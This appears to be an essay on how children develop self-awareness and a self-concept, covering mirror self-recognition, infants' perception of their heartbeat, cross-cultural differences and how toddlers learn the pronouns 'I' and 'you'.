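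By two months, infants also explore the effects of their own actions. Rochat and Tricia Striano gave infants a pacifier that produced sounds when they sucked on it. Two-month-olds sucked differently when the pitch rose and fell with the pressure of their sucking than when it varied at random. Newborns showed no such difference.

By five months, infants can match the sight of their movements to the feeling of them. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, describe an experiment that Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson published in 1985. Five-month-olds saw live video of their own legs beside a film of another infant's legs. All the infants wore yellow booties to make their legs look alike. In another version, the second film was an earlier recording of the infant's own legs, which removed any remaining difference in appearance. Infants looked longer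 at the film that did not match their movements, even when a bib hid their real legs. Infants wearing the bib could not see their legs directly, so they must have compared what they saw on the screen with what they felt.

Using legs avoided a problem with earlier experiments that used faces. When an infant looks at a live image of their own face, its eyes always meet theirs. This is not always true of a recording, so infants could have told the two apart by eye contact alone.

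Infants also become familiar with their own faces early. Bahrick and colleagues showed infants recordings of their own face beside another baby's, and from three months they looked longer at the other baby. Most of the parents said they showed their baby a mirror at least once a day, so the infants' own faces were probably familiar to them. This does not show that they recognised the faces as their own, since a mother's face is also familiar to her baby. The preference is also inconsistent. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* reports that infants who failed the mirror test described below looked longer at their own face than at another child's.

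Infants may also perceive signals from inside their bodies. In *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy*, Maister, Tang and Tsakiris (2017) recorded the heartbeats of 29 five-month-olds while showing them a cartoon character that moved up and down with a sound at each movement. The character moved in time with the infant's heart on some trials and 10 per cent faster or slower on others. Infants looked at the mismatched character for 5.2 seconds on average and at the matching one for 4.2 seconds. They looked longer at both the faster and slower versions, so a preference for fast rhythms does not explain the result.

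Later results are less consistent. Tünte, Hoehl and colleagues (2025), in *Respiratory and cardiac interoceptive sensitivity in the first two years of life*, used a modified version of the task with infants of 3, 9 and 18 months. Overall, the infants looked longer at the character that matched their heartbeat. This was the opposite of the earlier finding and of the researchers' prediction for the two older groups. The results for the 18-month-olds alone were inconclusive, perhaps because there were only 28 infants in that group. Another research team had found no preference in infants of five to seven months.

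Opposite preferences do not strictly conflict, because an infant who prefers either rhythm must be able to tell the two apart. But researchers who accept a preference in either direction are more likely to find one by chance. *Measuring Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy in Infancy* counts only four studies of infants' heartbeat perception that used such methods. It is therefore less certain that infants perceive their heartbeat than that they can match the sight of their legs to the feeling of them.

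### The mirror mark test

An infant could do everything described so far without a self-concept. Researchers usually test for one with a mirror and a mark on the child's face. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) used the following procedure in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*.

1. The infant looks in a mirror.
2. An experimenter covers the mirror and secretly puts a blue dot on the infant's nose.
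3. Ten seconds later, the experimenter uncovers the mirror.
4. The infant passes if it touches its face on or near the dot while looking at its reflection.

An infant who takes its reflection for another child has no reason to reach for its own nose. The test works only if the infant has not felt the dot. Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022) checked this in a similar test, reported in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, and none of the infants touched the dot before seeing the mirror.

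Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, reports that in Western samples roughly half of children pass the mirror test by 18 months and almost all by 24 months. Rochat describes younger infants smiling and cooing at their reflection, whereas two-year-olds often freeze, tuck their heads into their shoulders or hide their faces behind their hands.

Some researchers, including Yeung and colleagues, also ask the child who is in the mirror and count "me" or the child's own name as a pass. This is a sensible way to find every child who recognises itself, but it makes the results less useful for deciding whether self-recognition depends on language. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues counted only touching in their experiment with 18-month-olds.

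### What passing the test shows

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that an animal could pass the mirror test without any concept of itself. It would need to learn that what it sees in the mirror corresponds to what happens on its own body, and to use the mirror to guide its hand. This requires the animal to distinguish sensations from its own body from other sensations, which any animal must do to avoid bumping into things. Heyes was writing about primates, but the argument applies equally to toddlers.

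If Heyes is right, it is puzzling that children take so long to pass the mirror mark test. Infants can reach for things they see by four months and match movements they see to movements they feel by five months. But Bahrick and colleagues point out that a child also has to understand how mirrors reflect things and want to remove the mark. Either might take another year to develop without any change in how the child represents itself.

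Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler, however, argued in 2013 that passing the mirror test need not show any self-awareness beyond knowing what one looks like. A child might know its own face, notice an extra blue dot on the face in the mirror, and investigate. *How to grow a self* suggests that the brain may have separate representations of one's body as seen directly and as seen by others. It describes two cases in which people's perception of their bodies was impaired when they viewed them directly but not when they viewed them in a mirror. Two cases are only preliminary evidence, but they suggest that recognising one's reflection could be a fairly specialised ability.

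Hauser thinks the mirror test measures at most one kind of self-representation, and that children don't acquire "the" self-concept at a single moment. Infants seem to distinguish their own attention from other people's at 9 to 12 months, well before most of them pass the mirror test. Yet even at 18 months they cannot think of themselves as having beliefs that might be false. On this view, the important change at around 18 months is one step in a long process.

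Other changes accompany passing the mirror test, and they are the best reason to think that it shows more than knowledge of one's appearance. Southgate cites studies in which children who pass are more likely to show embarrassment and empathy, and to use personal pronouns. Knowing what one looks like would not obviously make one embarrassed, let alone more responsive to other people's feelings. But these are correlations, which could arise because some children develop faster in every respect. They also do not show whether mirror recognition comes before or after words like "me".

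### Children who fail the test

Failing the mirror test is harder to interpret than passing it, particularly outside Western cities. Heidi Keller and colleagues compared toddlers of 18 to 20 months from different cultures. Over 50 per cent of one group passed, but under 4 per cent of Nso toddlers in rural Cameroon did. Joscha Kärtner and colleagues later found higher pass rates in cities in Germany and India than in villages in India and Cameroon, so the difference is not simply between Western and non-Western countries.

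Much older children sometimes fail the test. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports that most of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years did not touch the mark in a simplified version. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* considers it unlikely that such children cannot separate themselves from other people. That must be right, since an ordinary five-year-old can say its name and what it did yesterday. Most of these children had also used language for years, so knowing a language is evidently not enough to make a child touch the mark.

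Children may fail the mirror mark test for reasons unrelated to self-awareness. Some have seldom seen a mirror. Broesch and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect cultural differences in autonomy. A child who is not used to acting on their own initiative in front of an unfamiliar adult might recognise themselves and still leave the mark alone.

A study of a rural farming community in Vanuatu suggests that some of the difference is in timing. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months. Only 29 per cent passed, and the youngest of these was 24 months old, but most children passed by the end of their third year. If the researchers had tested only up to the age when almost all Western children pass, they would have concluded that the children there did not recognise themselves.

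Petrović and colleagues also put marks on the children's legs and looked for embarrassment and grooming in front of the mirror. Children who passed the face test tended to do better on the leg test and to show more of both behaviours. This is a reason to treat a pass as evidence of self-recognition in Vanuatu as well as in Denmark. It does not show whether the children who failed lacked a self-concept or only lacked experience with mirrors.

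### What changes at about 18 months

Adults remember information better when it concerns themselves. If children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror when they develop a self-concept, they should begin to show this memory bias at about the same time. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues looked for this bias in 73 Danish infants aged 17 to 21 months.

An experimenter introduced two boxes, one belonging to the infant and the other to a puppet called Sven. The experimenter then held up 16 unfamiliar toys one at a time, said whether each was for the infant or for Sven, and put it in its owner's box. Afterwards, the infants saw a picture of each toy next to one of a slightly altered version. If they consistently looked longer at one of the two, they must have remembered something about the original.

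Infants who failed the mirror test remembered only Sven's toys, while those who passed tended to remember their own toys better than his. The two groups were similar in age and performed similarly on a test of self-control, so greater maturity is less likely to explain the difference. But the evidence that infants who passed remembered their own toys better was weak, and their memory for those toys was not reliably better than chance. The bias was clearer in a second experiment, in which 82 German-speaking children aged 20 to 40 months remembered their own toys but not the other character's.

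The researchers also asked parents whether their children used their own names or words such as "I" and "mine", and found no evidence that this affected memory. In the younger group, however, the results were about equally likely whether or not pronoun use mattered, so the bias could still be linked to learning to talk about oneself.

It is strange that infants remember a puppet's toys and forget their own. Southgate, who worked on the experiment, had proposed that infants are at first biased towards whatever other people attend to. Young infants can do little for themselves and have much to learn from adults, so what matters to an adult may be more worth remembering. Once children have a self-concept, they would have a reason to remember what matters to themselves.

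Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, found a more striking version of this bias. Infants watched a video in which a woman saw an object go into one hiding place. A curtain then blocked her view while the object moved to a second hiding place. The object later reappeared from one of the two places. Nine-month-olds' pupils widened more when it came from the second place, where it really was, as if they had expected it where the woman last saw it. They did not make this mistake when she had watched the object move. At 18 months, infants were instead surprised when the object came from the first place. Too few of the older infants took the mirror test to show whether this change was related to self-recognition.

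Children who represent their own view of a situation might also notice when it conflicts with somebody else's. Yeung and colleagues tested this with similar videos and 50 infants of 18 months, half of whom had passed the mirror test. In some videos, a ball moved from one box to another out of a character's sight. When the character was about to look for the ball, pupils widened more in infants who had passed the test than in those who had failed. Yeung and colleagues think this was because the infants who had passed noticed a conflict between where they knew the ball was and where the character thought it was.

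This is weaker evidence than the memory experiment. The groups did not differ in one of the two main planned analyses. In a second set of videos, the ball left the scene, which should have made the conflict less noticeable, but the difference between the groups did not change reliably between the two kinds of video. Pupils also widen when people are surprised or make an effort. Neither group correctly anticipated where the character would look.

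### A self-concept from being looked at

Bahrick and colleagues report that the psychologist Ulric Neisser thought children understand themselves conceptually only after they acquire language. Southgate has since proposed how an infant who does not understand any words could develop a self-concept.

Southgate's account begins with the heartbeat, which is usually too predictable to notice. When a mother looks into her baby's eyes, the baby's heart rate changes. Southgate proposes that this unexpected change makes the baby aware of its heartbeat, and that the brain's response to the heartbeat marks the feeling as belonging to the baby's own body. After many such episodes, the baby associates being looked at with this feeling.

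Towards the end of their first year, infants also begin to understand that people look at things. If a mother looks behind a screen, her baby expects something to be there. When she looks at the baby, it expects her to be looking at something, but does not yet know what. Southgate thinks it fills this gap with the bodily feeling it associates with being looked at. The baby's first self-concept is then the idea of something that can see and be seen. Over the following years, the child adds its past, its preferences and eventually its beliefs about itself to this concept.

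| Step in the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Being looked at changes an infant's heart rate | Infants' hearts speed up when someone looks at them, but not when the person looks away |
| The change makes infants aware of their heartbeat | Indirect. Six-month-olds who had more eye contact with a caregiver were better at detecting their heartbeat |
| The brain's response to the heartbeat marks a feeling as one's own | Mainly from adults, whose response is stronger when they think about themselves or hear their name |
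| Infants associate being looked at with this feeling | Untested |
| Infants expect people to be looking at something | Some evidence at 8 months, and strong evidence by 12 |
| Infants look for the target when someone looks at them, and fill the gap with the bodily feeling | Untested |

The most important part of the account is the untested idea that infants fill the gap with a feeling, because this is supposed to explain how a feeling becomes a concept. But an infant could associate its mother's gaze with a feeling without concluding that the feeling is related to what she is looking at. It might suppose, for example, that she is looking at its hat. Southgate argues that the feeling is most likely to fill the gap because it occurs at the same time as the gaze, but many other things also occur then.

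Some evidence from different cultures fits the account. In one study, infants who had more mutual eye contact at three months were more likely to recognise themselves in a mirror at 18 to 20 months. Southgate also notes documented differences in eye contact in several of the populations where children pass the test late. But parents who spend a lot of time face to face with their babies may also talk to them more, show them more mirrors and encourage them to act independently. An experiment would have to separate these influences before we could attribute the difference to eye contact.

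Children born blind would be a hard test, since they never see anyone look at them. Southgate allows that affectionate touch and adults' sing-song baby talk also change infants' heart rates, and might have the same effect as being looked at. She knows of no evidence that infants take touch to be about something, as they do a gaze. Speech is a better candidate, and if it worked this way, a baby could benefit from its mother's tone of voice long before it understood her words.

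If Southgate is right, children do not need language to acquire a self-concept, so developmental dependence is false for self-concepts as well as for minimal self-awareness. So far, she has shown how a self-concept could develop without words, but not that it does.

### Self-consciousness as a social construction

Marraffa and Meini (2024), in *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down*, give other people an even larger role. They accept that young infants receive information about their own bodies, but deny that infants sense those bodies as their own. They think that a newborn has only fragmented perceptions of its body, and that infants "are already agents but do not yet know it".

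Marraffa and Meini follow William James in holding that people cannot know that they exist without knowing something about what they are like. They think children first acquire such knowledge in the second year, when they form an image of their whole body by seeing themselves as their caregivers see them. They give a similar account of emotions. At first, a baby's feelings are only good or bad, and more or less intense. When the baby is upset, a parent may respond with an exaggerated sad face. The baby can already recognise sadness in other people, and gradually learns that the parent's expression goes with its own state.

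The disagreement with Rochat is partly about what to call self-consciousness. A baby can sense a kick as its own without knowing anything about itself as a person. But there is also a real disagreement about how unified a baby's perceptions of its body are. The experiment with live video of legs is evidence that these perceptions are not completely fragmented, because five-month-olds evidently connect what they see with what they feel. It does not show that an infant senses its legs, face and heartbeat as parts of one body. Testing several parts of the body together would be more informative.

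Marraffa and Meini also need to explain how a baby could learn about itself from a parent's face. The baby has to connect the sad expression with its own distress, not just conclude that the parent is sad. This seems to require some prior ability to distinguish itself from the parent. Marraffa and Meini can reply that the baby needs only to detect that the expression regularly follows the crying, which it might do without any sense that the crying is its own. Southgate takes a position between theirs and Rochat's. She thinks the heartbeat has a special connection with the self from the start, but that infants come to feel this connection partly through being looked at.

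Children may not need words to construct a self with other people. In Marraffa and Meini's account, infants learn about their bodies and emotions from how caregivers look at and respond to them. Language becomes important later, when children use inner speech to work out what they are thinking, and when adolescents begin to turn their memories and plans into a life story.

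## What children must grasp to use "I", "you" and "she"

A child who correctly says "I fell" is almost certainly thinking about themselves. Learning the word "I" might make this possible, in which case a self-concept would depend on language. Or children might be able to learn the word only once they can think about themselves. Which is more plausible depends partly on what a speaker must understand to use "I", and partly on the mistakes children make with it.

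### Words that change what they refer to

Suppose Emma's father says to her, "You have my hat", and Emma replies, "I have your hat." They agree about who has the hat, but they use different pronouns to say so. These pronouns have shifting reference, which means that "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "you" to whoever the speaker is talking to.

Names are simpler than pronouns because "Emma" refers to Emma no matter who says it. A child can learn the name by noticing which person it goes with, but a child who learned pronouns this way would get them wrong. Emma's father calls her "you" and himself "I", so if she copied him, she would say "You have my hat" to tell him that she had his hat. This mistake is called pronoun reversal.

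"She" and "he" normally refer to someone outside the conversation. If Emma's mother tells Emma's father "She has your hat", "she" is Emma, and it would still be Emma if her father said it. Moyer, Harrigan and colleagues point out in *2-year-olds' comprehension of personal pronouns* that third-person pronouns can keep the same referent when the speaker changes. But the child has to work out who is not taking part in the conversation and which of those people the speaker means.

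"You" is particularly hard to learn from speech addressed to the child. A child hears both her parents call themselves "I", which is a clue that the word can refer to different people. But whenever anybody speaks to her, "you" refers to her. To discover that it can refer to someone else, she has to listen to people talking to each other.

Yuriko Oshima-Takane tested whether children learn from such overheard speech. In her experiment, as Moyer and colleagues describe it, parents pointed to themselves and said "me", then pointed to the child and said "you". None of the children who played this game directly with a parent learned to point to themselves when saying "me". When the parents played it with each other while the child watched, four out of seven children did. Oshima-Takane and colleagues also found that second-born children were ahead of first-borns with pronouns, though not with language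 in general. One would expect this if overheard speech matters, because second-borns hear their parents talk to an older sibling.

### Why a name cannot replace "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making the mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the aisle. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his cart.

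Perry would have expressed his new belief by saying "I am making a mess". He argues that the belief no longer explains why he stopped if we replace "I" with anything else:

- **A description.** He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess.
- **A name.** Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry".
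- **Pointing.** If he had seen himself in a mirror without realising it, he might have said "He is making a mess" and walked faster to catch the man.

An indexical is a word whose reference depends on the context, such as who is speaking or when. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because no other kind of expression can replace it in explaining why people act. "Now" is essential too, since a professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

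A toddler who mistakes its reflection for another child may fail the mirror mark test for the same reason that Perry would have chased the man in the mirror.

*Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) defends the claim that some indexicals are essential, which some philosophers deny in any interesting sense. Even if Perry is right, his claim does not imply that first-person belief requires a word for "I". He uses the sentence "I am making a mess" to classify a state that leads people to look in their own shopping carts. He says that being disposed to say the sentence is one criterion for being in that state, "at least for articulate sincere adults". A child who cannot talk might be in a similar state and show it by their actions.

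### Bermúdez's paradox

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), José Luis Bermúdez argues that our explanations of first-person words and thoughts seem circular. The book concerns a conflict between two claims.

1. We have to explain the ability to use "I" in terms of the ability to think first-person thoughts.
2. We can explain the ability to think a certain kind of thought only by explaining the ability to express it in language.

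The first claim is plausible because using "I" properly takes more than making a sound that happens to refer to oneself. Metapsychology's review of *The Paradox of Self Consciousness* quotes Bermúdez's remark that one cannot use the word in this way "without knowing that one is thinking about oneself". The second claim, which he calls the Thought-Language Principle, has attracted philosophers because sentences are much easier to analyse than thoughts. Together, however, the claims are circular, because they explain the use of "I" in terms of thoughts about oneself and then explain those thoughts in terms of the use of "I".

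If a child needs first-person thoughts to learn "I", and needs "I" to have first-person thoughts, it is hard to see how the child could acquire either. The child might acquire both gradually, with a little progress in one allowing a little in the other, but that still requires a starting point.

Bermúdez gives up the second claim. In a later paper, he argues that conceptual self-consciousness develops from nonconceptual self-awareness, which is found in vision, the sense of one's own body, spatial reasoning and interactions with other people (Bermúdez 2001). A representation is nonconceptual if a creature can have it without having the concepts we would use to describe it. For example, a baby might see a toy as within reach without having the concept of reaching or of itself. Nonconceptual self-awareness is close to minimal self-awareness, and the five-month-olds who matched the sight of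 their legs to the feeling of them seem to have had information of this kind.

Such information may not be about the baby in the sense that self-consciousness requires. The blog post *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* accepts that nonconceptual representations exist and suggests understanding them as a kind of know-how, but questions whether they can amount to self-consciousness. A baby that knows how to reach a toy may not represent itself at all, just as a desert ant can keep track of its nest without representing itself.

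I think this objection limits Bermúdez's answer but doesn't bring back the circularity. Even if a baby's sense of its body falls short of a first-person thought, such a thought could still develop from it, as long as something other than language can drive that development. Southgate's account of how babies learn from being looked at is one proposal for how this might happen.

### How "you" resembles "I"

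The linguist Stephen Wechsler (2010), in *What 'you' and 'I' mean to each other*, extends Perry's point to "you". If another shopper had said "John Perry is making a mess", Perry might not have looked in his own cart, for instance if he had forgotten his name. But "You are making a mess", said to him, would have made him think "I am making a mess".

On Wechsler's account, "I" indicates that the speaker is thinking of himself or herself in this first-person way, and "you" prompts the person addressed to do so. Anyone else has to infer what that person is thinking, which takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to other people. A child should therefore find it fairly easy to say "I" and to understand "you" when addressed, but harder to understand another person's "I" or to call someone else "you".

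Wechsler has good evidence that adults understand the words in this way. When a teacher tells a class "Write your name at the top of the page", each pupil writes his or her own name. If "your" only had to refer to someone the teacher was addressing, a pupil could obey by writing a classmate's name.

He also uses the theory to explain why surveys of hundreds of languages have found none with a special word for "you" that means several people being addressed and nobody else. "Y'all", for example, can include friends who are not there. This makes sense if people addressed with a plural "you" each understand it to mean a group that includes them, without specifying who else is in it.

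The theory is less convincing about children. Wechsler says that theory of mind is not fully developed until roughly three and a half or four, and cites young children's pronoun mistakes as evidence for his view. But most children use "I" and "you" correctly well before then. He could reply that this requires only a simple form of theory of mind, such as understanding that other people also think about themselves. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to tell from the theory when the mistakes should stop.

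### Four hypotheses about learning pronouns

*The acquisition of personal pronouns' comprehension and production in French-speaking children* (Xavier, Villières and colleagues, 2025) describes four hypotheses about how children learn pronouns. The speech-role hypothesis is that children understand from the start that pronouns correspond to roles in a conversation. The name hypothesis is that they first treat pronouns as names. The person-role hypothesis is that they first learn whichever pronouns refer to themselves. The perspective-shifting hypothesis is that a child who reverses pronouns is trying out another person's point of view.

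| Hypothesis | Expected order | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-role | A fixed sequence | Few reversals |
| Name | No particular order | Consistent reversals, in both speaking and understanding |
| Person-role | "I" first when speaking, "you" first when spoken to, "she" or "he" first when overhearing | Missing pronouns rather than reversed ones |
| Perspective-shifting | No particular order | Occasional reversals by children who understand pronouns well |

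Different hypotheses could be true of different children, or of the same child at different times. They also differ in how much they imply about self-awareness. A child who treats "you" as its own name has misunderstood a word, while a child who speaks from its mother's point of view must be able to imagine that point of view, at least roughly.

### When children understand and use each pronoun

Girouard, Ricard and Décarie (1997), in *The acquisition of personal pronouns in French-speaking and English-speaking children*, tested the first three hypotheses on 12 French-speaking and 12 English-speaking children. They collected data every two months from the age of 18 months until the children had acquired all the pronouns.

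According to Xavier and colleagues, the children understood all three persons at about the same time, between 21 and 22 months. They began to say "I" at 26 months, about three months before they began to say "you" and "she" or "he" at 29 months. Another summary gives 25 and 28 months, but the one-month difference matters little because researchers saw the children only every two months.

None of the three hypotheses fit the results very well. The children did not master pronouns in the order the speech-role hypothesis predicts. The person-role hypothesis was right about the children only when they were speaking, and the name hypothesis was partly supported. Confusion about pronouns was also fairly common when the children listened to other people talking to each other.

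Children may say "I" first because they mostly want to talk about themselves. The order therefore doesn't show that they understand themselves before they understand others, especially since they understood first-, second- and third-person pronouns at about the same age.

The person-role hypothesis has particular trouble explaining how children understand "she". It predicts that a girl should find "she" the easiest pronoun when two adults talk about her in front of her, because "she" then refers to her. Rosalind Charney, who proposed the hypothesis, tested this with girls of about 18 to 30 months. A toy was under a photograph of the girl, her mother or the experimenter, and the clue was "It's under my picture", "your picture" or "her picture". When an adult gave the clue directly to the girls, they did better with "your" than with "my", as Charney expected. But "her" was the hardest in every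 condition, including when a girl overheard it and it referred to her.

Moyer and colleagues thought the game was too unnatural to show what children know. In their version, an experimenter hid a block in one of three boxes and gave a clue such as "It's in my box". On other trials, a second experimenter, who was building a wall nearby, interrupted to ask for the block and told the first experimenter where it was. The child overheard this and then helped find the block.

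In one study, 43 two-year-olds usually chose the correct box for first-, second- and third-person pronouns, whether they were being spoken to or overhearing. Girls made more mistakes than boys with the third person. Both experimenters were women, so "her box" could have been anyone's when the child was a girl, while "his box" could only have been the boy's. The children may also have worked out "she" by ruling out the boxes that "I" and "you" would have meant. The result is therefore better evidence that two-year-olds understand "I" and "you" than that they have fully mastered "she".

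It also casts doubt on Wechsler's account. These children understood "I" and "you" in conversations between other people, which he thinks requires theory of mind. But they were all under three, and he thinks theory of mind is not fully developed until at least three and a half.

### Whether children talk about minds first

If children need to understand other people's points of view to learn pronouns, that understanding should come first. In *About me, you and her*, Smolík and Chromá looked for evidence of this order in recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged about 20 months to three years. They measured social understanding by counting the different mental-state words the children used, such as "see", "sad", "want" and "think". They measured mastery of pronouns by counting the different forms used in each grammatical person, such as "I", "me", "my" and "mine" for the first person.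 They adjusted both counts for the number of utterances in the recording.

Comparing these numbers within a single recording would not be very informative. A child who says "I want" a lot will use more pronouns and more mental-state words at the same time. Smolík and Chromá instead used each recording to predict the next one:

1. They took the variety of mental-state words in one recording.
2. They tested whether it predicted the variety of pronouns in the child's next recording, after allowing for age, earlier pronoun use and the average length of the child's utterances, a standard measure of grammatical level.
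3. They ran the same test in the other direction, from pronouns to later mental-state words.

The variety of children's mental-state words predicted the variety of pronouns they later used in all three persons, but pronouns did not predict later mental-state words. The effect was largest for the second person ("you"). When a child's variety of mental-state words was one standard deviation higher, their later variety of second-person forms was 0.24 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.13 for the first person and 0.14 for the third.

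Grammatical level predicted third-person pronouns but not first- or second-person ones. Its effect on third-person pronouns (0.31) was larger than that of mental-state words. This may be because "he", "him", "his", "she" and "her" are more grammatically demanding. Xavier and colleagues found that French-speaking children were still improving after age eight at using pronouns in complicated sentences, such as "he gives it to him".

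Smolík and Chromá had expected mental-state words to matter more for "I" and "you" than for "she", because who "I" and "you" refer to depends on who is speaking. They did not find this, so they suggest that social understanding helps children talk about people in general. Another possibility is that "she" also requires a child to keep track of who is speaking to whom, since the child must choose whether to call someone "she" or "you".

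This kind of analysis shows which ability tends to come first, but not whether it causes the other. Some third ability could improve children's mental-state words a little earlier than their pronouns. The effects were also modest, there were only 12 children, and the total number of mental-state words, unlike their variety, did not predict later pronoun use. The measure of mastery is also crude, because a child who used "you", "your" and "yours" would get full marks for the second person even if they used all three to refer to themselves.

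The more important limitation is that mental-state words are themselves part of language, so the study cannot show that children understand minds before they have words. It suggests only that they learn some words for minds before they master pronouns. Research on visual perspective-taking comes closer to showing this early understanding. Ricard, Girouard and Décarie (1999) followed 12 French-speaking and 12 English-speaking children from 18 months and found that success with pronouns correlated with knowing what another person can and cannot see. That knowledge need not be verbal, though the correlation does not show that children need it to learn pronouns.

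### Children who call themselves "you"

Some typically developing children reverse pronouns, although reversal is often associated with autism. *Individual differences in pronoun reversal* (Evans and Demuth, 2011) describes a study by Dale and Crain-Thoreson of 30 very early talkers. At 20 months, 17 reversed a pronoun at least once in two hours. Those 17 used "you" correctly more often than the others used it at all. Children who never reverse pronouns may therefore be avoiding the difficult ones until they understand them.

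Consistent reversal is much rarer. Evans and Demuth studied recordings of a girl called Naima, who began to speak at 11 months and had a vocabulary in the 99th percentile at 18 months. From 19 to 28 months, she used 93 per cent of her second-person pronouns for herself. She said "There's blueberry on your face", for example, when the blueberry was on her own face. But she used "I", "me" and "my" correctly 95 per cent of the time.

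| Age | "You" and "your" reversed | "I", "me", "my" and "mine" reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 28 months | 243 of 262 | 13 of 258 |
| 29 to 30 months | 0 of 44 | 0 of 201 |

Only 5 per cent of Naima's reversed pronouns were in imitations of her parents, so she was not simply repeating what adults said. Evans and Demuth conclude that she took "you" to be another name for herself. This supports part of the name hypothesis, but the full hypothesis also predicts that she would call her mother "I", which she rarely did. She was an only child at the time, so she probably had few chances to hear people call anyone else "you".

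Her reversals stopped suddenly. In the last session with reversals, she said she was reading "my flap book", corrected it to "your flap book", and then changed it back. She made no mistakes in the next two months of recordings. Such a sudden change is consistent with her having worked out what the word meant. The change coincided with a family holiday, when she may have overheard more conversation, but she may also have reached a stage where she could understand other points of view.

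Other children reversed pronouns in different ways. Oshima-Takane studied a boy, David, who at 23 months reversed 94 per cent of his first-person pronouns and all his second-person ones. He also had trouble understanding pronouns, so he fits the name hypothesis better than Naima does. He stopped reversing them at about the same age as Naima, around the time of a trip to see relatives.

Shula Chiat studied a boy, Matthew, who reversed pronouns only some of the time and seemed to understand them perfectly well. She suggested that he was sometimes speaking from the other person's point of view, for instance by saying what he expected them to say. Her recordings covered only about a month, so it is hard to know whether this was a lasting habit.

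Reversing pronouns does not show that children confuse themselves with other people. Oshima-Takane pointed out that children who did so should also mix up people's names, and researchers have not seen this in the typically developing children who reverse pronouns.

A child who calls itself "you" may still have first-person thoughts. At 28 months Naima said "You want Mommy to get Naima's nursie for you", and when her mother asked whether that meant she wanted to nurse, she said yes. She was asking for something she wanted herself, so she seems to have had the first-person thought and used the wrong word. A child without first-person thoughts might instead think of "you" as one more person in the room, much as Perry could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without checking his own cart.

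Naima also used "I" correctly, so her first-person thoughts may have depended on having that word. David is a better test, because he hardly ever used "I" for himself at 23 months. If his requests were like Naima's, a child can have first-person thoughts without knowing what "I" means. But David did call himself "you", so his case doesn't show whether a child could have these thoughts without any word for himself or herself.

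## Whether self-awareness appears when children begin to say "I"

Immanuel Kant thought that something important happens when a child first says "I". In the opening section of *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View*, he describes a boy who can already talk fairly well but calls himself by name, saying that Karl wants to eat or walk. Perhaps a year later, Karl begins to say "I", and from that day he never goes back to his old way of speaking. Kant writes that a light seems to have dawned on the boy, who before only felt himself and now thinks himself. The German text is in *§1 de la Antropología en sentido pragmático* (Complutense University of Madrid, 2014).

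Feeling oneself and thinking oneself correspond roughly to minimal self-awareness and a self-concept. Read in this way, the remark suggests an argument:

1. A child who says "I" is expressing a thought about itself.
2. A child who does not yet say "I" has no thoughts about itself.
3. Having a self-concept means being able to have such thoughts.
4. So children acquire a self-concept when they begin to say "I".

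The third step is the definition of a self-concept, so the argument depends on the first two. Even if both are true, the conclusion is only about timing. Learning the word might give Karl the concept, or he might learn the word because he has just acquired the concept.

Kant may not have accepted this argument himself. Earlier in the same section, he says that human beings are persons even before they can say "I", because they already have the "I" in thought. But Ehrsam (2023), in *Kant on First-Person Speech and Personhood*, argues that Kant thought first-person speech helps make self-awareness possible, rather than merely expressing a self-awareness that exists without speech. Kant's text partly supports both readings, and he admits that the change in the child would be rather hard to explain.

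### One child's words for herself

Kant's claim that the child never goes back is easier to test than his claim about thought. In 1908 the American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley published *A Study of the early use of self words by a child*, based on notes about how his third child learned to refer to herself. He followed the girl, whom he calls B, from soon after birth until she was 32 months old.

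| B's age | Words she used for herself |
|---|---|
| 21 months | "I see" and "I do", apparently as echoes |
| 22 months | The first clear "I", and occasionally "my", "me" and "baby" |
| 23 months | No regular word for most of the month, then "baby" |
| 24 months | Mostly "baby" at first, with "I" overtaking it later |
| 25 to 27 months | "I", "baby", "she" and, for part of this time, "you" |
| 28 to 31 months | Mostly "I", with "baby" and "she" becoming less common |
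| 32 months | "She" has disappeared |

After B began to say "I", she constantly went back to other words for herself. Cooley noted, a month after B's first clear "I", that she had no word for herself in regular use. At 27 months she said "I like cake! She likes cake! Baby likes cake!" in quick succession. One such child is enough to refute a rule about all children, though we cannot tell from Cooley's notes how many children are like her.

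The notes also give reason to doubt that a child who says "I" must be thinking about itself. B's earliest phrases with "I" were copied from what her family had just said. When she wanted to be picked up, she said "I carry", which Cooley traced to the question "Shall I carry you?" He thought she had learned the phrase whole, as a name for the action. Even a correct sentence could be copied. When B dropped a toy and said "I get it for you", she was repeating something her mother often said, and may have meant only that somebody should pick it up.

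More recent researchers have had the same difficulty. Naima, the girl who called herself "you", went through a stage at about 25 months of beginning almost every utterance with "I think". Evans and Demuth treated the phrase as a routine and left 344 instances out of their analysis. If they had counted them, Naima would have appeared to reflect on her own opinions constantly.

Cooley recorded the first fairly clear case of a meaningful "I" when B was 22 months old. While pulling thread from some spools and making them spin, she said "Makee go, makee go", hesitated, and then sang "I makee go" to herself. Nobody had just said this to her, and she had added the "I" to a phrase she was already using. This is reasonable evidence that she was thinking of herself as the one who made the spools turn. So a child's first meaningful "I" may come some time after its first "I", and an observer has to judge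 which uses are meaningful.

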